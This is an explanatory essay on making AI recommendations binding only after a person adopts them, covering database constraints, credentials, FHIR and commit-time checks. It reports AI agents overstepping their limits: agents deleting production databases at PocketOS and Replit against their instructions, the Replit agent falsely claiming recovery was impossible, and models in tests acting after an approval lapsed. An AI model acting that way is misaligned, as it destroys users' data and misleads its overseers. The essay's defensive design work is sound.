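A log of approvals does not show whether they could have stopped anything. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) therefore labels each approval by how enforceable it was. A "pre-execution gate" can pause an action before it has effects, while "observe-only" evidence arrives afterwards. Two benefits offices could have identical adoption records even if one office's payment had gone out before its record arrived.

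If engineers meet the first two demands, they gain a strong guarantee. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a theorem about a gate that sits outside the language model and decides by fixed rules. If the gate is correct and every privileged action passes through it, no sequence of model outputs, however persuasive, can cause an action the gate denies. The paper calls this an authorisation guarantee because the model may still suggest harmful actions. The guarantee has another limit when the gate requires a human to adopt the recommendation, because the model's text can persuade the caseworker to adopt it.

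The third demand is a reason to use simple checks rather than a second AI model. Matching a case, an amount and a delegation takes a few lines of code that an auditor can read. *NOMOS* (2026) compared a fixed gate of this kind with a language model that judged each proposed change. The gate took about three microseconds per decision. With a locally run model doing the checking, the agent completed 16 percent of tasks correctly in all five attempts, 16 points lower than with the gate.

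### The ranking of safety measures

Safety engineers have long held that making an error impossible is better than telling people to avoid it. ISMP Canada's *Rank Order of Error Reduction Strategies*, a list for medication safety, puts "forcing functions and constraints" first. A forcing function blocks the next step until somebody has done the right thing. Automation is second and standardisation third, followed by reminders, checklists and double checks. Rules and policies are fifth and education is sixth. AHRQ's *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide*, from the US healthcare quality agency, also counts forcing functions among the "stronger actions".

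This ranking only partly supports structural enforcement. Software that blocks unadopted recoveries is a forcing function, the type of measure at the top of the list. But the step it forces, a person reviewing a model's work, resembles a double check. Double checks are fourth on the Canadian list, below automation, so someone who took the order literally might remove the caseworker.

The best evidence for the ranking comes from physical accidents. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies covering 120 interventions. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when nobody at the workplace had to decide to use them. Training alone was not effective. About a third of the studies were high quality and a quarter were moderate quality. The literature search ended in 2015.

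A machine guard keeps a worker's hand away from the blade whatever the worker is thinking. A check for adoption prevents a bypass in the same way, because it blocks the payment whether or not anyone remembers the rule. It does not protect against a caseworker adopting a wrong recovery, because the caseworker still has to decide to look. The accident studies therefore support using software to enforce the formal property, but they provide much less evidence about the judgement behind each adoption.

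Evidence from healthcare is thinner. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified 42 safety measures that teams in four British hospitals had planned. Under a standard hierarchy, 35 were weak "administrative" controls and only one was a forcing function. That one, prescribing software that required a pharmacist to check each prescription before its release, resembles the adoption rule. Liberati and colleagues criticized the hierarchy rather than the hospitals' choices. They argued that it lacks validity in healthcare because it treats all training as the same and ignores whether a measure fits the hazard. If staff don't know a procedure, for example, teaching them may work better than new equipment. The study did not test which of the 42 measures reduced harm, so it casts doubt on the ranking but does not disprove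 it.

*Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (2023), a review of how hospitals learn from incidents, found that hospitals widely use such hierarchies on minimal empirical evidence. Lan, Weatherby and colleagues (2025), in *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations*, show how easily hospitals can come to judge success by the ranking itself. Their Toronto hospital network raised the share of "system-focused" recommendations made after serious incidents from 16 to 30 percent. Preventable harm also fell, but several other safety projects were running at the time, so Lan and colleagues could not attribute the fall to the change.

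### What policy has to supply

The formal property contains the term auth_i(p, c, x), which engineering cannot define. A legislature, minister or manager has to choose which grades of staff may order which recoveries. If the office gives every trainee unlimited authority, the monitor will correctly pass every recovery a trainee adopts.

Software can enforce some requirements much better than others. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) assesses five requirements for a hypothetical AI purchasing agent. "Purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval" scores high for enforcement while the agent runs, because the amount is known beforehand and the rule is clear. The requirement that supplier rankings remain fair, explainable and contestable scores low, and Koch leaves it to design, audit and human review. Thresholds, exceptions and ownership belong to a separate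 governance layer, so even the EUR 5,000 limit is set outside the software.

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) turns this into a test. A requirement is a candidate for enforcement by software if the software can observe the event in time, the rule is clear enough to decide, and intervening will reduce the risk without defeating the task. A requirement that fails any of these conditions but leaves evidence should be checked by audit instead. Koch and Wellbrock call vague requirements in software "misplaced" runtime rules rather than failed ones. Both papers are design proposals without experiments of their own, though their sorting agrees with Schneider's proof where they overlap. The requirement that an adoption exist passes the test. The requirement that the caseworker consider the case fails because software can't observe consideration, and the requirement that it be fair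 to recover money from someone who has just lost a job fails because fairness isn't clear enough for software to decide.

People must define exceptions too. A court may order an immediate payment, or a system failure may leave caseworkers unable to sign. Software can provide an emergency route only after somebody has decided which circumstances justify it, who may use it and who reviews its use. Managers also have to choose how many cases to send to people. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that human approval is an action that a governance mechanism can invoke, not a mechanism in its own right. A fleet of agents can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review, and a series of harmless-looking steps can lead a reviewer to approve the last step of a violation.

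People also still have to judge the quality of decisions. The log for this case would satisfy the formal property even if an auditor phoned the employer and learned that the disputed wage entry was back pay after all, and that the office should have recovered 1,380 euros.

Software can do some of the work of drafting rules. In *NOMOS*, a commercial language model converted a written policy into 15 rules at a cost of $1.02, and the gate rejected one of them when loading them. Someone still has to compare the other 14 with the policy and decide whether to put them into force.

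### Rules that admit and people who adopt

Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe a design called "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose" that puts much of this theory into practice. A language model proposes an action, and a separate set of executable rules admits it or refuses it with a reason. In their example, the model has to tell a prospective student, Nora, which documents a master's programme requires. The rules allow it to look up the requirements and to finish with an answer. If it proposes sending Nora an offer of admission, the rules refuse the action, and the next request to the model includes the reason. The task ends after at most four steps, and counts as complete only if the record shows a successful look-up, whatever the model reports.

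The design limits what can happen, but a proposal it admits may still be bad. Handschuh and colleagues report one demonstration run and no measurement of the pattern's effect on its own. One of the failures they name is the "Decorative Check", which the software computes and stores although nothing depends on the result. An adoption record that the payment system never reads would be an example. They also found that in one system built for a programming competition, code outside the rules recorded a "yes" when the judging model could not be reached.

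A person takes part in this pattern only where the rules call for one. Suppose the benefits office turns a supervisor's standing approval of small recoveries into a rule that admits them automatically. The log will then show a proposal, an admission and a decision, but no event adopt(p, c, x), because no person p adopted the recovery. A monitor for the adoption property would block the payment. A programmer could get round this by logging the supervisor as the adopter of every recovery the rule admits. The monitor would then let the payments through, but each record would credit her with judging a case she had never seen. It would be more accurate to log the admission as a separate kind of event, with the version of the rule and the name of whoever put it into force. The office would then have to acknowledge that these outputs bind without adoption, and find a legal basis for that.

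## Data constraints: making an unadopted decision impossible to record

Engineers write a data constraint into the definition of a table, and the database applies it to every program that adds a row, including programs written later by people who don't know about the adoption rule. The invented benefits office needs three tables and a list of staff for its database to reject decisions that nobody has adopted.

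### Three tables

The model writes its proposals to this table:

```sql
CREATE TABLE recommendation (
  rec_id   int  PRIMARY KEY,
  case_id  int  NOT NULL,
  content  text NOT NULL,
  UNIQUE (rec_id, case_id)
);
```

`NOT NULL` means that a column may not be empty. The table has no status column, so nobody can turn a proposal into a decision by changing one word. Adoptions go into a table of their own:

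```sql
CREATE TABLE adoption (
  adoption_id   int  PRIMARY KEY,
  rec_id        int  NOT NULL,
  case_id       int  NOT NULL,
  adopter       int  NOT NULL REFERENCES staff,
  content_hash  text NOT NULL,
  adopted_at    timestamptz NOT NULL,
  FOREIGN KEY (rec_id, case_id)
    REFERENCES recommendation (rec_id, case_id),
  UNIQUE (adoption_id, case_id, content_hash)
);
```

A foreign key is a link that the database accepts only if the row it points to exists. Each adoption must link to a proposal for the same case and to an adopter in the staff table, which lists only people, not programs. The content hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if even one digit of the amount changes. The adoption screen computes the hash from the text the caseworker sees when she signs, so if she has lowered the amount, the table stores the hash of her version.

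The payment system reads only the decision table:

```sql
CREATE TABLE decision (
  decision_id   int  PRIMARY KEY,
  adoption_id   int  NOT NULL UNIQUE,
  case_id       int  NOT NULL,
  content       text NOT NULL,
  content_hash  text NOT NULL
    CHECK (content_hash = fingerprint(content)),
  FOREIGN KEY (adoption_id, case_id, content_hash)
    REFERENCES adoption (adoption_id, case_id, content_hash)
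);
```

`fingerprint` is a function that the office defines once, using a standard method such as SHA-256. The database recomputes the fingerprint of every decision and looks for an adoption with the same number, case and fingerprint. `UNIQUE` lets each adoption support only one decision, so one signature cannot produce two recoveries. The `NOT NULL` on the adoption number is essential because SQL by default skips a foreign-key check when a linked column is `NULL`.

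One more line makes the history append-only for the office's programs, which can then correct a mistake only by adding a row:

```sql
REVOKE UPDATE, DELETE ON recommendation, adoption, decision
  FROM office_programs;
```

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) proposes a similar record for the labels that AI agents attach to industrial data. When a reviewer rejects an agent's argument, the system stops counting it but keeps it on file. If the reviewer rewrites the argument instead, the system keeps both versions.

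These tables do not check whether the caseworker's delegation covered 1,840 euros on the day she signed. A foreign key can only check that a matching row exists. To compare amounts and dates, the office would need a trigger, a short program that the database runs before it accepts a row. Another trigger could reject a decision if the caseworker had withdrawn her adoption.

### One accepted write and three refused

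Suppose a caseworker has adopted the 1,840-euro recovery in case 77, and the database has stored this as adoption 501. Four programs now try to add rows (the fingerprints are invented and shortened):

```sql
-- accepted
INSERT INTO decision VALUES
  (901, 501, 77, 'recover 1840 euros', '3f9a');

-- refused: no adoption
INSERT INTO decision VALUES
  (902, NULL, 78, 'recover 620 euros', 'c07e');

-- refused: the adopter is not a person
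INSERT INTO adoption VALUES
  (502, 312, 78, 9000, 'c07e', now());

-- refused: nobody adopted this amount
INSERT INTO decision VALUES
  (903, 503, 79, 'recover 900 euros', '81d2');
```

The database accepts decision 901 because adoption 501 exists, concerns case 77, has the same fingerprint and has not supported a decision before.

In case 78, a nightly job that records the model's proposal directly fails because the adoption number is empty. A programmer then changes the job to first write an adoption under the model's own account, number 9000. That also fails, because the staff table has no such number. In case 79, the caseworker reduced the model's 900 euros to 600 and adopted that as adoption 503, but a faulty program sends the original text. Its fingerprint is correct for 900 euros but doesn't match the adoption.

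If the programmer had used a real caseworker's number instead of 9000, the database would have accepted the false adoption. Preventing that depends on who holds the credentials for writing to the table.

### Proposals and orders in health records

FHIR, an international standard that many hospitals use to exchange health data, makes a similar distinction. The standards organisation HL7 maintains it. HL7's *Pattern Request* sets out what records such as prescriptions and referrals should have in common, although individual record types may depart from it. Each record must state an intent and a status. HL7's *RequestIntent* (2023) defines a *proposal* as a suggestion that authorises nobody to act, a *plan* as an intention that authorises nobody else to act, and an *order* as both a demand and an authorisation for action. The status can be draft, active, on hold, revoked, completed, entered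 in error or unknown.

A proposal should never turn into an order. Instead, according to HL7's element definitions, the ordering system creates a new record with the intent "order" and a `basedOn` link to the proposal, much as the benefits office's decision links back through an adoption. HL7's *Clinical Order Workflows*, a draft guide for FHIR R4, prohibits systems from updating an order's intent. R4 is an older version of FHIR, but MITRE's *FHIR Versions* forecasts that it will remain the main one in the United States through 2030.

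FHIR provides a common vocabulary and a field for each label, but it leaves most of the adoption rule to whoever runs the server. The requester is optional in the pattern and may be a device, so a valid order need not name a person. FHIR also sets no rules about later changes. HL7 notes that a generic server could let someone alter the patient, the requester or the quantity on a completed request. Servers may forbid such changes, but a hospital that wants to enforce adoption would have to configure its server to do so.

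FHIR keeps proposals and orders in the same kind of record, so software that reads them has to check both the intent and status labels. A pharmacy program that collected every prescription record marked "active" would also pick up active proposals, which no doctor had ordered. Even an active order is not by itself a signal to start work. Under *Clinical Order Workflows*, an order becomes actionable when it carries a particular tag, when there is a task to fulfil it, or when a message implies that it should be fulfilled. HL7 advises against treating orders as actionable in other circumstances.

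The standard also has a code for *reflex orders*, which nobody signs individually. Software generates them from an earlier order and its first results, for example when a laboratory runs a second test because the first was abnormal. The original order may be the only human decision behind them.

None of these labels shows whether AI was involved. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide still in development, requires a label on every record that AI has influenced, but the label does not show whether a clinician reviewed the content. A fuller provenance record can name the reviewer, but the guide makes it optional. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem at two German medical practices with about ten doctors. A language model turns dictated speech into suggested records, and the software stores them with their provenance only after a doctor approves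 them, so other software cannot mistake an unapproved record for an approved one.

HL7's *CDS Hooks* standardises how a hospital's record system requests advice from outside software, including when a clinician is ready to sign an order. At that point, Health Samurai explains, the order is still a draft. The outside software returns *cards*, which may contain information, links and suggested actions. The record system applies a suggested action only if the clinician selects it, and Ramesh points out that this changes only the draft on the screen. The record system can also report which suggestion the clinician accepted, or the reason for overriding the card.

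Version 2.0 of CDS Hooks added *system actions*, which the record system applies automatically. HL7's Da Vinci guide for American insurers requires them for coverage information. When a doctor orders a scan, the insurer's software can add a note to the order on whether the patient's plan covers the scan and whether it needs prior authorisation. The hospital's system stores the note "without any user intervention". The doctor's order stands, but if a booking clerk sees "not covered" and cancels the appointment, an output that no person adopted has in effect decided whether the patient gets the scan.

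### Checking the approval when the action happens

The benefits office's tables check a decision when a program records it, but the office pays the money later. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, put the check at the point of action. Their main example is a coding agent that proposes a change to a program. A reviewer approves the change in one place, but the agent holds the credential for merging it in another, so the merge can go ahead without the approval. A log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't solve this, because it doesn't identify the version she saw or the policy in force.

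In their design, only a small program called an adapter holds the credential for the irreversible action. The system writes each approval to an append-only ledger, along with the evidence shown to the reviewer. Before acting, the adapter checks four conditions:

- **Coverage:** the route that this case actually took included the required approval step. An approval on a different route does not count.
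- **Pinning:** the approval was made under the policy version and ledger contents that the system fixed when the transaction began.
- **Identity:** the item about to take effect has the same hash as the item approved. If the reviewer edited it, the ledger stores hashes of the original, the edit and the result.
- **Reuse and automation:** an earlier decision can serve again only if the context matches, the earlier reviewer's credentials still suffice, and the system writes a new record that leads back to the original decision. A rule can replace the reviewer only if the checks declared for that rule have passed.

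If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. Most of these conditions are stricter than the benefits office's schema, which stores neither the evidence nor the policy version. The condition on reuse and automation is looser than the adoption rule, because it lets a rule approve something no person has seen. An office could keep the rest of the design and require a person's approval every time.

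Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the coverage check on 999 artificial plans with 333 different branching layouts. They injected three kinds of fault: a missing approval step, a step of the wrong kind, and a step that covered only some of the branches. The software accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. They call this a unit test of the algorithm and say it does not measure resistance to bypasses in real use.

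They also replayed 271,035 records of past human reviews. The replay reproduced the reviewed item's hash in all 252,386 cases where the item had survived. They then calculated how many reviews the system could have skipped by reusing decisions and applying rules, and how often the result would have differed from the person's decision.

| Type of review | Records | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews with a different outcome |
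|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes by AI agents | 33,056 | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Machine translations for Wikipedia | 236,532 | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | about 38% |

Much of the disagreement over translations came from one rule, which waived review for short passages from low-risk sources if they passed checks on terminology and structure. About 63 percent of the outcomes it added differed from the translator's. Bindschaedler and colleagues could trace these disagreements to the rule because the ledger recorded which rule had approved each passage. Their figures also imply that with reuse alone, when the source text and language pair matched an earlier case exactly, roughly a third of the reused outcomes differed from the translator's. Some of these differences may be stylistic, since two good translators can word a sentence differently, but the differences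 are still a reason not to treat a person's approval of one case as approval of the next one that looks the same.

The design has not been tested on a working approval system. The public records contained no proof of reviewers' credentials, so Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the credential check with invented credentials. The design handles one reviewer per approval and gives no protection if an attacker controls the adapter or the ledger. It also depends on the stored evidence being complete, because a replay cannot recover anything the reviewer saw elsewhere. A valid record shows that an approval covered the action under the right policy, but the approval itself may have been a mistake.

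### State machines and their failures

A state machine restricts a process to a fixed set of states and permitted moves between them. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes one that helps underwriters decide whether to insure a business. A language model drafts an analysis of the application, a second model criticises the draft, and the first model revises it. The process can enter the Record state, where the outcome becomes final, only after the underwriter accepts, changes or overrides the result. The model's output must fit a format that has fields for a recommendation, supporting facts and unresolved questions, but none for carrying out a binding action.

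In 25 tests of these limits, the first model suggested actions beyond its authority seven times when working alone. With the critic, the count fell to zero. Leaving out the field therefore did not stop the model from overstepping in the text it was allowed to write, though a suggestion in a text field does not issue a policy. Roy and Singh do not report testing whether a program could reach the Record state without the underwriter, which would have tested the boundary more directly. They also used curated examples rather than an insurer's live files.

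In *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, Agbedo and Qu (2026) studied AI recommendations to change network security settings. Their state machine moves between Monitor, Alert and Enforce only after checking who is asking, on what evidence, and whether the move is permitted. It then checks that all the firewalls have reached the same state and reverses the change if they haven't. Agbedo and Qu ran each of 36 scenarios twice with the same inputs, once with the state machine and once with a script that imitated human operators. They scored each run from 0 to 1 on whether the records made the change traceable, named who was responsible and were complete, and on whether any necessary reversal finished within 60 seconds. The state machine averaged 0.972 and the script 0.720. The state machine scored higher in 26 scenarios, tied in nine and scored lower in one.

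The difference is hard to interpret because no people took part, the firewalls were simulations, and the scoring rules differed slightly between the two procedures. Agbedo and Qu acknowledge all of this. The two failures they found are more useful to a database designer.

In the scenario where the state machine scored lower, an unauthenticated user tried to move from Alert to Enforce. The software correctly refused but kept no record of the attempt. The benefits office's schema has the same problem, since the three refused writes leave no row in any of its tables. The office needs a separate log for refusals, written outside the transaction, because the database undoes everything in a transaction that fails. The log could show, for example, that a nightly job has failed two hundred times, which may mean somebody is trying to build a bypass, perhaps without realising it.

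In the other failure, a firewall connection responded so slowly that the reversal took about 121 seconds, twice the limit. The state machine detected the problem but could not make the other system respond faster.

### How unadopted outputs still get through

A constraint controls what a table can contain, but not how other systems use the data they read from it. In Roy and Singh's design, the Decision state produces only a recommendation, but the recommendation field can contain the word "Bind". The underwriter knows that this is only a recommendation, but a billing system that received the field on its own might start a policy. The benefits office could cause the same error by sending a debt collector a file in which "complete" means that the model has finished its analysis. Exporting only rows from the decision table, each with its adoption number, would be safer.

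Default values and placeholder names can satisfy a constraint even when nobody has adopted the recommendation. `NOT NULL` guarantees only that a column contains something. If a programmer avoids error messages by making the `adopter` column default to the caseworker assigned to the case, every adoption will name a real person, including adoptions that person never saw. Adding a "System User" to the staff table has a similar effect, though it is easier to spot. An auditor could look for adopters who appear thousands of times in a minute or at three in the morning. FHIR has a better way to handle missing information. It reserves the status "unknown" for cases where the system that wrote the record does not know the status.

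Engineers may be tempted to invent adoptions during a bulk import. If the office moves 400,000 old decisions into the new database, none of them will have an adoption row. The engineers could switch off the constraint during the import, but they might forget to switch it back on, or never check the rows that came in while it was off. They could also generate 400,000 adoptions with a script, but then real and invented approvals would look alike. A separate table for old decisions would avoid both problems. Otherwise, as Akhtar and Freeman describe, an engineer investigating a false alarm in a building months later cannot tell whether the wrong label on a sensor came from a model, a reviewer or a bulk import.

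Content can also change after approval without changing the hash. If the office computes the hash from "recover 1840 euros" and a template later generates the letter, someone can edit the template and change what the claimant reads. The hash should therefore cover the finished letter, which in *Pintarich* also came from a template. The evidence can change too, for example if the employer corrects the payroll file the day after the caseworker signs. Wang and colleagues require a new comparison if the agreed state of a project has changed since an agent made its proposal. The office could similarly store the version of the payroll file with each adoption and hold the recovery if a newer version exists.

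The database's constraints do not apply to copies outside it. An analyst might export the recommendation table to a spreadsheet, name it "Recoveries, March" and send it to the finance team, who upload it to the payment system. Copying can also spread mistakes. In Akhtar and Freeman's example, a wrong label on one air-handling unit spreads across many buildings when staff copy its settings to other units of the same model. Correcting the original record does not correct the copies. The payment system could catch such errors by looking up each adoption number in the original database just before it pays, provided every payment goes through this check.

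## Access controls: who may propose, sign and carry out a decision

The benefits office's database accepts a forged adoption from any program that can write to the adoption table and supply a real caseworker's number. Two old principles of computer security limit who can do that: *least privilege*, which gives each person and program only the permissions its work requires, and the separation of duties that Clark and Wilson called for. In the invented office, they might lead to these permissions:

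| Account | Write proposals | Adopt outcomes | Deduct from payments | Change permissions or table rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Caseworker | No | Up to 2,000 euros | No | No |
| Supervisor | No | Any amount | No | Approves changes |
| Payment system | No | No | Only for adopted decisions | No |
| Database administrator | No | No | No | Enters approved changes |

When a caseworker signs, the office's software adds the rows to the adoption and decision tables. It takes the adopter's number from her login, so a program can't supply another person's number.

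A single wrong entry that let the model's account deduct from payments would defeat all of this. The decision table would still reject every unadopted outcome, but the account could make deductions without going through it. Permission to change the access rules would have the same effect, since the account could then give itself the right to deduct. Permission to adopt outcomes would do less harm on its own, because the database accepts only people as adopters.

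### Who holds the key

A program shows that it is allowed to act by presenting a *credential*, such as a password or a token (a long string of characters that works like a key). *Credential confinement* means that only the component that checks for an adoption holds the credential needed to carry out the action. In the benefits office, that component is the payment system. Someone who took control of the model could fill the proposals table with nonsense but could not take money from a claimant.

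An agent that runs with its user's credentials breaks this arrangement. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose guarded commits depend on confining the agent, point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and networks but typically run terminal commands with the user's credentials within reach. Before agents, the person who approved a change usually also carried it out in their own login session, so one credential covered both steps. An agent in a caseworker's session can sign whatever she can sign, and the database will record her as the adopter because the login is hers.

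PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database in April 2026 because an AI agent had access to a credential that could delete it. Its founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, in nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive operations that nobody had requested, and Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered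 the data.

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens limited to a single workspace or to a single environment within a project. Crane also wanted to limit the actions a token allows, so that one for managing domains could not delete anything. Least privilege requires limiting both where a token works and what it can do.

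Customers now have 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's API before it becomes final, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The delay would probably have spared PocketOS most of the damage, but it is not an adoption step, because an agent with the same token can still start a deletion that will become final if nobody notices in time.

### A code freeze that nobody could enforce

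Instructions had failed in a similar way in July 2025 at Replit, whose AI agent builds applications from users' descriptions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code and, after some database queries came back empty, deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles. It then falsely told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that he restored the data manually. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the application was a demo, although the data was real.

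Lemkin had not realised that the test version and the live application shared one database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the deletion "should never be possible" and that Replit had begun automatically separating test databases from live ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as a beta release. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the test database reach the live one when the user publishes the application. Replit first flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

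The new arrangement, like the benefits office's, has a proposal, an approval and a separate step that carries it out. It protects only the database. SaaStr complained that users still could not enforce a code freeze, because the agent could keep editing the code. One deletion doesn't show how often agents ignore instructions, but Replit's remedy was better than a twelfth warning because the separation works whether or not the agent follows them. The risk remains wherever an agent has access to live data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a later case in which an agent had access to a production server.

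### Checking again at the moment of commit

Authority can also lapse between the check and the action. Suppose the software confirms that the caseworker has adopted the 1,840-euro recovery, but she withdraws the adoption just before the payment system acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents CommitGate, a program that requires a complete, current justification when an action takes effect.

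Each justification needs a live approval that names the exact action, and the requested action must match it. The facts behind the approval must still be current, any earlier steps must be complete, and nobody may have cancelled the route by which the action runs. CommitGate also requires one justification to meet every condition. If J stands for a justification and s for a condition, the requirement is

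∃J ∀s: J satisfies s

A weaker check would accept a different justification for each condition:

∀s ∃J: J satisfies s

For example, the order matters if a caseworker adopts the recovery using version 7 of the payroll file and the employer then sends version 8. A colleague adopts the same recovery using version 8 but then withdraws that adoption. The weaker check finds a live adoption (the first) and an adoption based on the current file (the second), so it releases the money. CommitGate does not release it, because no live adoption is based on the current file.

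The component that carries out the action makes the final check in the same indivisible step as the action, so nothing can change in between. If separate systems handle approvals and payments, the approval system issues a single-use reservation that soon expires. Withdrawing the approval before then may not stop the payment. Santos-Grueiro proved the central safety properties in the proof checker Lean, assuming that every action passes through the gate and that the trusted components behave as specified.

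To show that the problem occurs in practice, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about since-fixed faults in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In twelve, the product carried out something the approval didn't cover, such as a command with arguments that the approval screen had left out. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting a script that a user had approved running. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they can't be used to estimate a general failure rate.

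Santos-Grueiro then gave five models tasks with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The models either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the status. Without CommitGate, they completed this many runs through an unauthorised action:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
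|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column includes more than disobedience, because the models had no way to discover some of the changes. A timely notice almost solved the problem for the three strongest models, but a notice can't help if the change comes after the model's last turn. In tests with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, the facts changed while a request was waiting for human approval. LangChain then carried out all 28 approved requests without checking the facts again. In matching runs with CommitGate's checks, the software refused all 28.

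The gate let through no unauthorised action in the main study, but that follows from the design, since the gate and the scoring applied the same rule. A comparison with weaker checks is more informative. One weaker check reread the approval in a separate step just before the change, and it failed in all 15 runs where the approval disappeared between the reread and the change. CommitGate with a reservation stopped the change every time and added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

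Strict checks also block legitimate work. When sixteen programs tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other fifteen approvals outdated. If the benefits office tied each adoption to the claimant's whole file, a new phone number would invalidate the adoption. Tying the adoption only to the payroll entries would avoid that, but somebody has to work out which facts matter.

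### Signing for controlled drugs

Since 2010, US law has allowed staff to prepare an electronic prescription for a controlled substance, such as an opioid, but only the practitioner whose name and registration number appear on it may sign it (Code of Federal Regulations, *Electronic Prescriptions*, 2010). This is probably the closest legal precedent for making software require a person's approval before an AI recommendation becomes binding, because the regulation specifies what prescribing software must block.

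Before a practitioner signs a prescription, the software has to show them the patient's name, the drug, the strength, the quantity and the directions, along with a statement that completing the login is a legal signature. While these remain on the screen, the practitioner confirms their identity with two of three things: something they know, such as a password; a biometric, such as a fingerprint; and a physical device. The software must not send an unsigned prescription. If anyone changes the required details after the practitioner has marked the prescription ready to sign, the practitioner has to review it again. Changing them after signing cancels the prescription.

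A practitioner may sign several prescriptions with one login, but only for a single patient and only after marking each one ready. Under the same rule, a caseworker in a benefits office could not approve recoveries from three hundred claimants with one click. The regulation also makes a prescription's validity depend on the software. If a required function was disabled when the practitioner signed, the prescription is not valid, even if the practitioner had read every word.

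The boundary still depends partly on a policy rule that practitioners must not share their password or let anyone else use their device. Those who fail to secure them can lose their registration. Software that receives the right password and device code can't determine who entered them. A fingerprint makes sharing harder, but the regulation doesn't require one. The software must analyse its audit trail every day for events such as attempted unauthorised access, but a prescription signed by an assistant with a borrowed device would look normal. Data on how often this happens seem to be scarce, so the regulation is better evidence that such a gate is feasible than that practitioners comply with it.

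### How nurses got around the barcode scanner

Research on hospital barcodes gives a better idea of what staff do when a check slows them down. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package, and the software warns of any mismatch with the order. For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues watched and interviewed staff at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006, and found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes.

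Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, carts and clipboards, or wore them on their belts, so they could scan them without going to the patient's bed. Some scanned one package several times instead of scanning each package. When a drug required a second nurse to confirm it, that nurse sometimes did so without looking. The causes of these workarounds included dead batteries, carts too big for the room, sleeping patients, wristbands that patients had chewed and, on some packages, barcodes covered by a label reminding staff to scan them.

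The software also let nurses override the check if they gave a reason. In one month at four of the hospitals, they did so for 10.3 percent of medications and 4.2 percent of patient identifications. They attributed more than three quarters of the medication overrides to a barcode that would not scan, without saying why it would not. An override at least leaves a trace, whereas scanning a barcode on a doorframe produces the same record as scanning one at the bedside, just as a caseworker's borrowed login produces a normal adoption record.

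Koppel and colleagues did not measure how often each workaround occurred or whether it harmed anyone. They also found signs that the scanners helped. In one year, 23,828 alerts at the four hospitals apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient. They recommended redesigning the equipment and the work around it, because repeating the rules might not reduce workarounds. The problem seems to persist. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review, found that a poor fit between the technology and clinical work can easily undermine the benefits. This is a reason for the benefits office to make the proper route quick. If the adoption screen times out during a phone call to an employer, caseworkers may start leaving their sessions open for each other.

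### Emergencies and administrators

For urgent cases, designers often add an emergency route, sometimes called "break-glass" access. The prescription rules have a narrow one that still requires the practitioner's signature. If an electronic prescription fails to reach the pharmacy, the software may print it, with a note of the failed attempt, for the practitioner to sign by hand. The pharmacist must then check that nobody has already dispensed the electronic version.

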